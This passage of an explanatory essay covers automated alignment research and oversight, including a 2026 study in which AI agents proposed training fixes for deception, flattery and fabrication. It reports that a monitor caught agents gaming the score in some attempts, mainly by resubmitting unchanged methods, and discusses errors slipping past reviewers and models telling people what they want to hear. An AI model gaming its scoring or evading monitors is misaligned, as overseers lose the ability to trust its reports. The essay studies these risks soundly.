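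Institutions weight the two approaches differently. Google DeepMind included debate in its 2025 safety approach, and UK AISI has outlined a safety case based on it. Anthropic hopes in *Automated alignment researchers* that better weak-to-strong methods will help keep much more capable models aligned. Its idea of using an honest copy of a model to help train the original would combine the two approaches. The Alignment Research Center has turned to explaining networks mathematically.

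Several of these organizations are also interested in having AI systems do alignment research. Leike hoped for this in 2023, again on the grounds that judging work is easier than producing it. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalization himself, but he and his colleagues quickly saw it was worth pursuing once Collin Burns proposed it.

Recognizing a promising idea may be much easier than recognizing a correct result. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is consistently flawed, such as deciding which research directions deserve more resources. They expect errors to be harder to spot in research done by AI than in research done by people, for three reasons. Developers train AI systems to win human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems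 may also make mistakes unlike any that people make. Finally, arguments about very capable systems may become too difficult for people to follow.

The first reason applies even if AI researchers make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose a body of work contains 80 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 that they catch 10% of the time, so they catch 74 of the 100. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. Reviewers would now catch only about 9 of the 26, or 35%. The research has far fewer errors, but a clean review is weaker evidence that a particular result is right.

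Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, people can try things, see what happens, and correct the errors they missed. This may not be possible if the error is a false conclusion that a very powerful system is safe to use.

### Could people judge automated alignment research?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately chose work that people can check. They gave AI agents ten known problems in language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared what they learned. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor.

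A separate program scored each attempt on three to five tests of the problem. It used the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero overall if any test showed no improvement. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one more test from them entirely.

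For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on the hidden test. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly reduced bad behavior in Petri, an automated tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't generalize in this way, which is more evidence that the choice of checkable questions matters.

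The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

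People could judge much of this research. Before seeing any results, the agents had to write a short paper explaining each method, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. Anyone who doubts a method can train a model with it and repeat the tests. A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The figure excludes cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

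In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is a small example of one model helping to align a stronger one, as Leike hoped. The set of tests was fixed, and the difference in ability between the models was small.

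Chen and colleagues exclude scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge because progress on them is hard to measure. Their agents therefore did well at alignment research that people already had a good way to score. Wen and Qiu's earlier agents worked on weak-to-strong training, but their work was also scored against known answers.

A model could pass all ten of these tests and still have a problem that nobody thought to test for. For example, on questions people can't check, it might tell them what they would conclude for themselves. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures first among the dangers of letting AI systems align one another. They suggest training a model to predict a new system's failures from the ones that people found in earlier systems. That model might warn developers about problems that resemble earlier ones, but its training data would leave out every failure that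 people never discovered.
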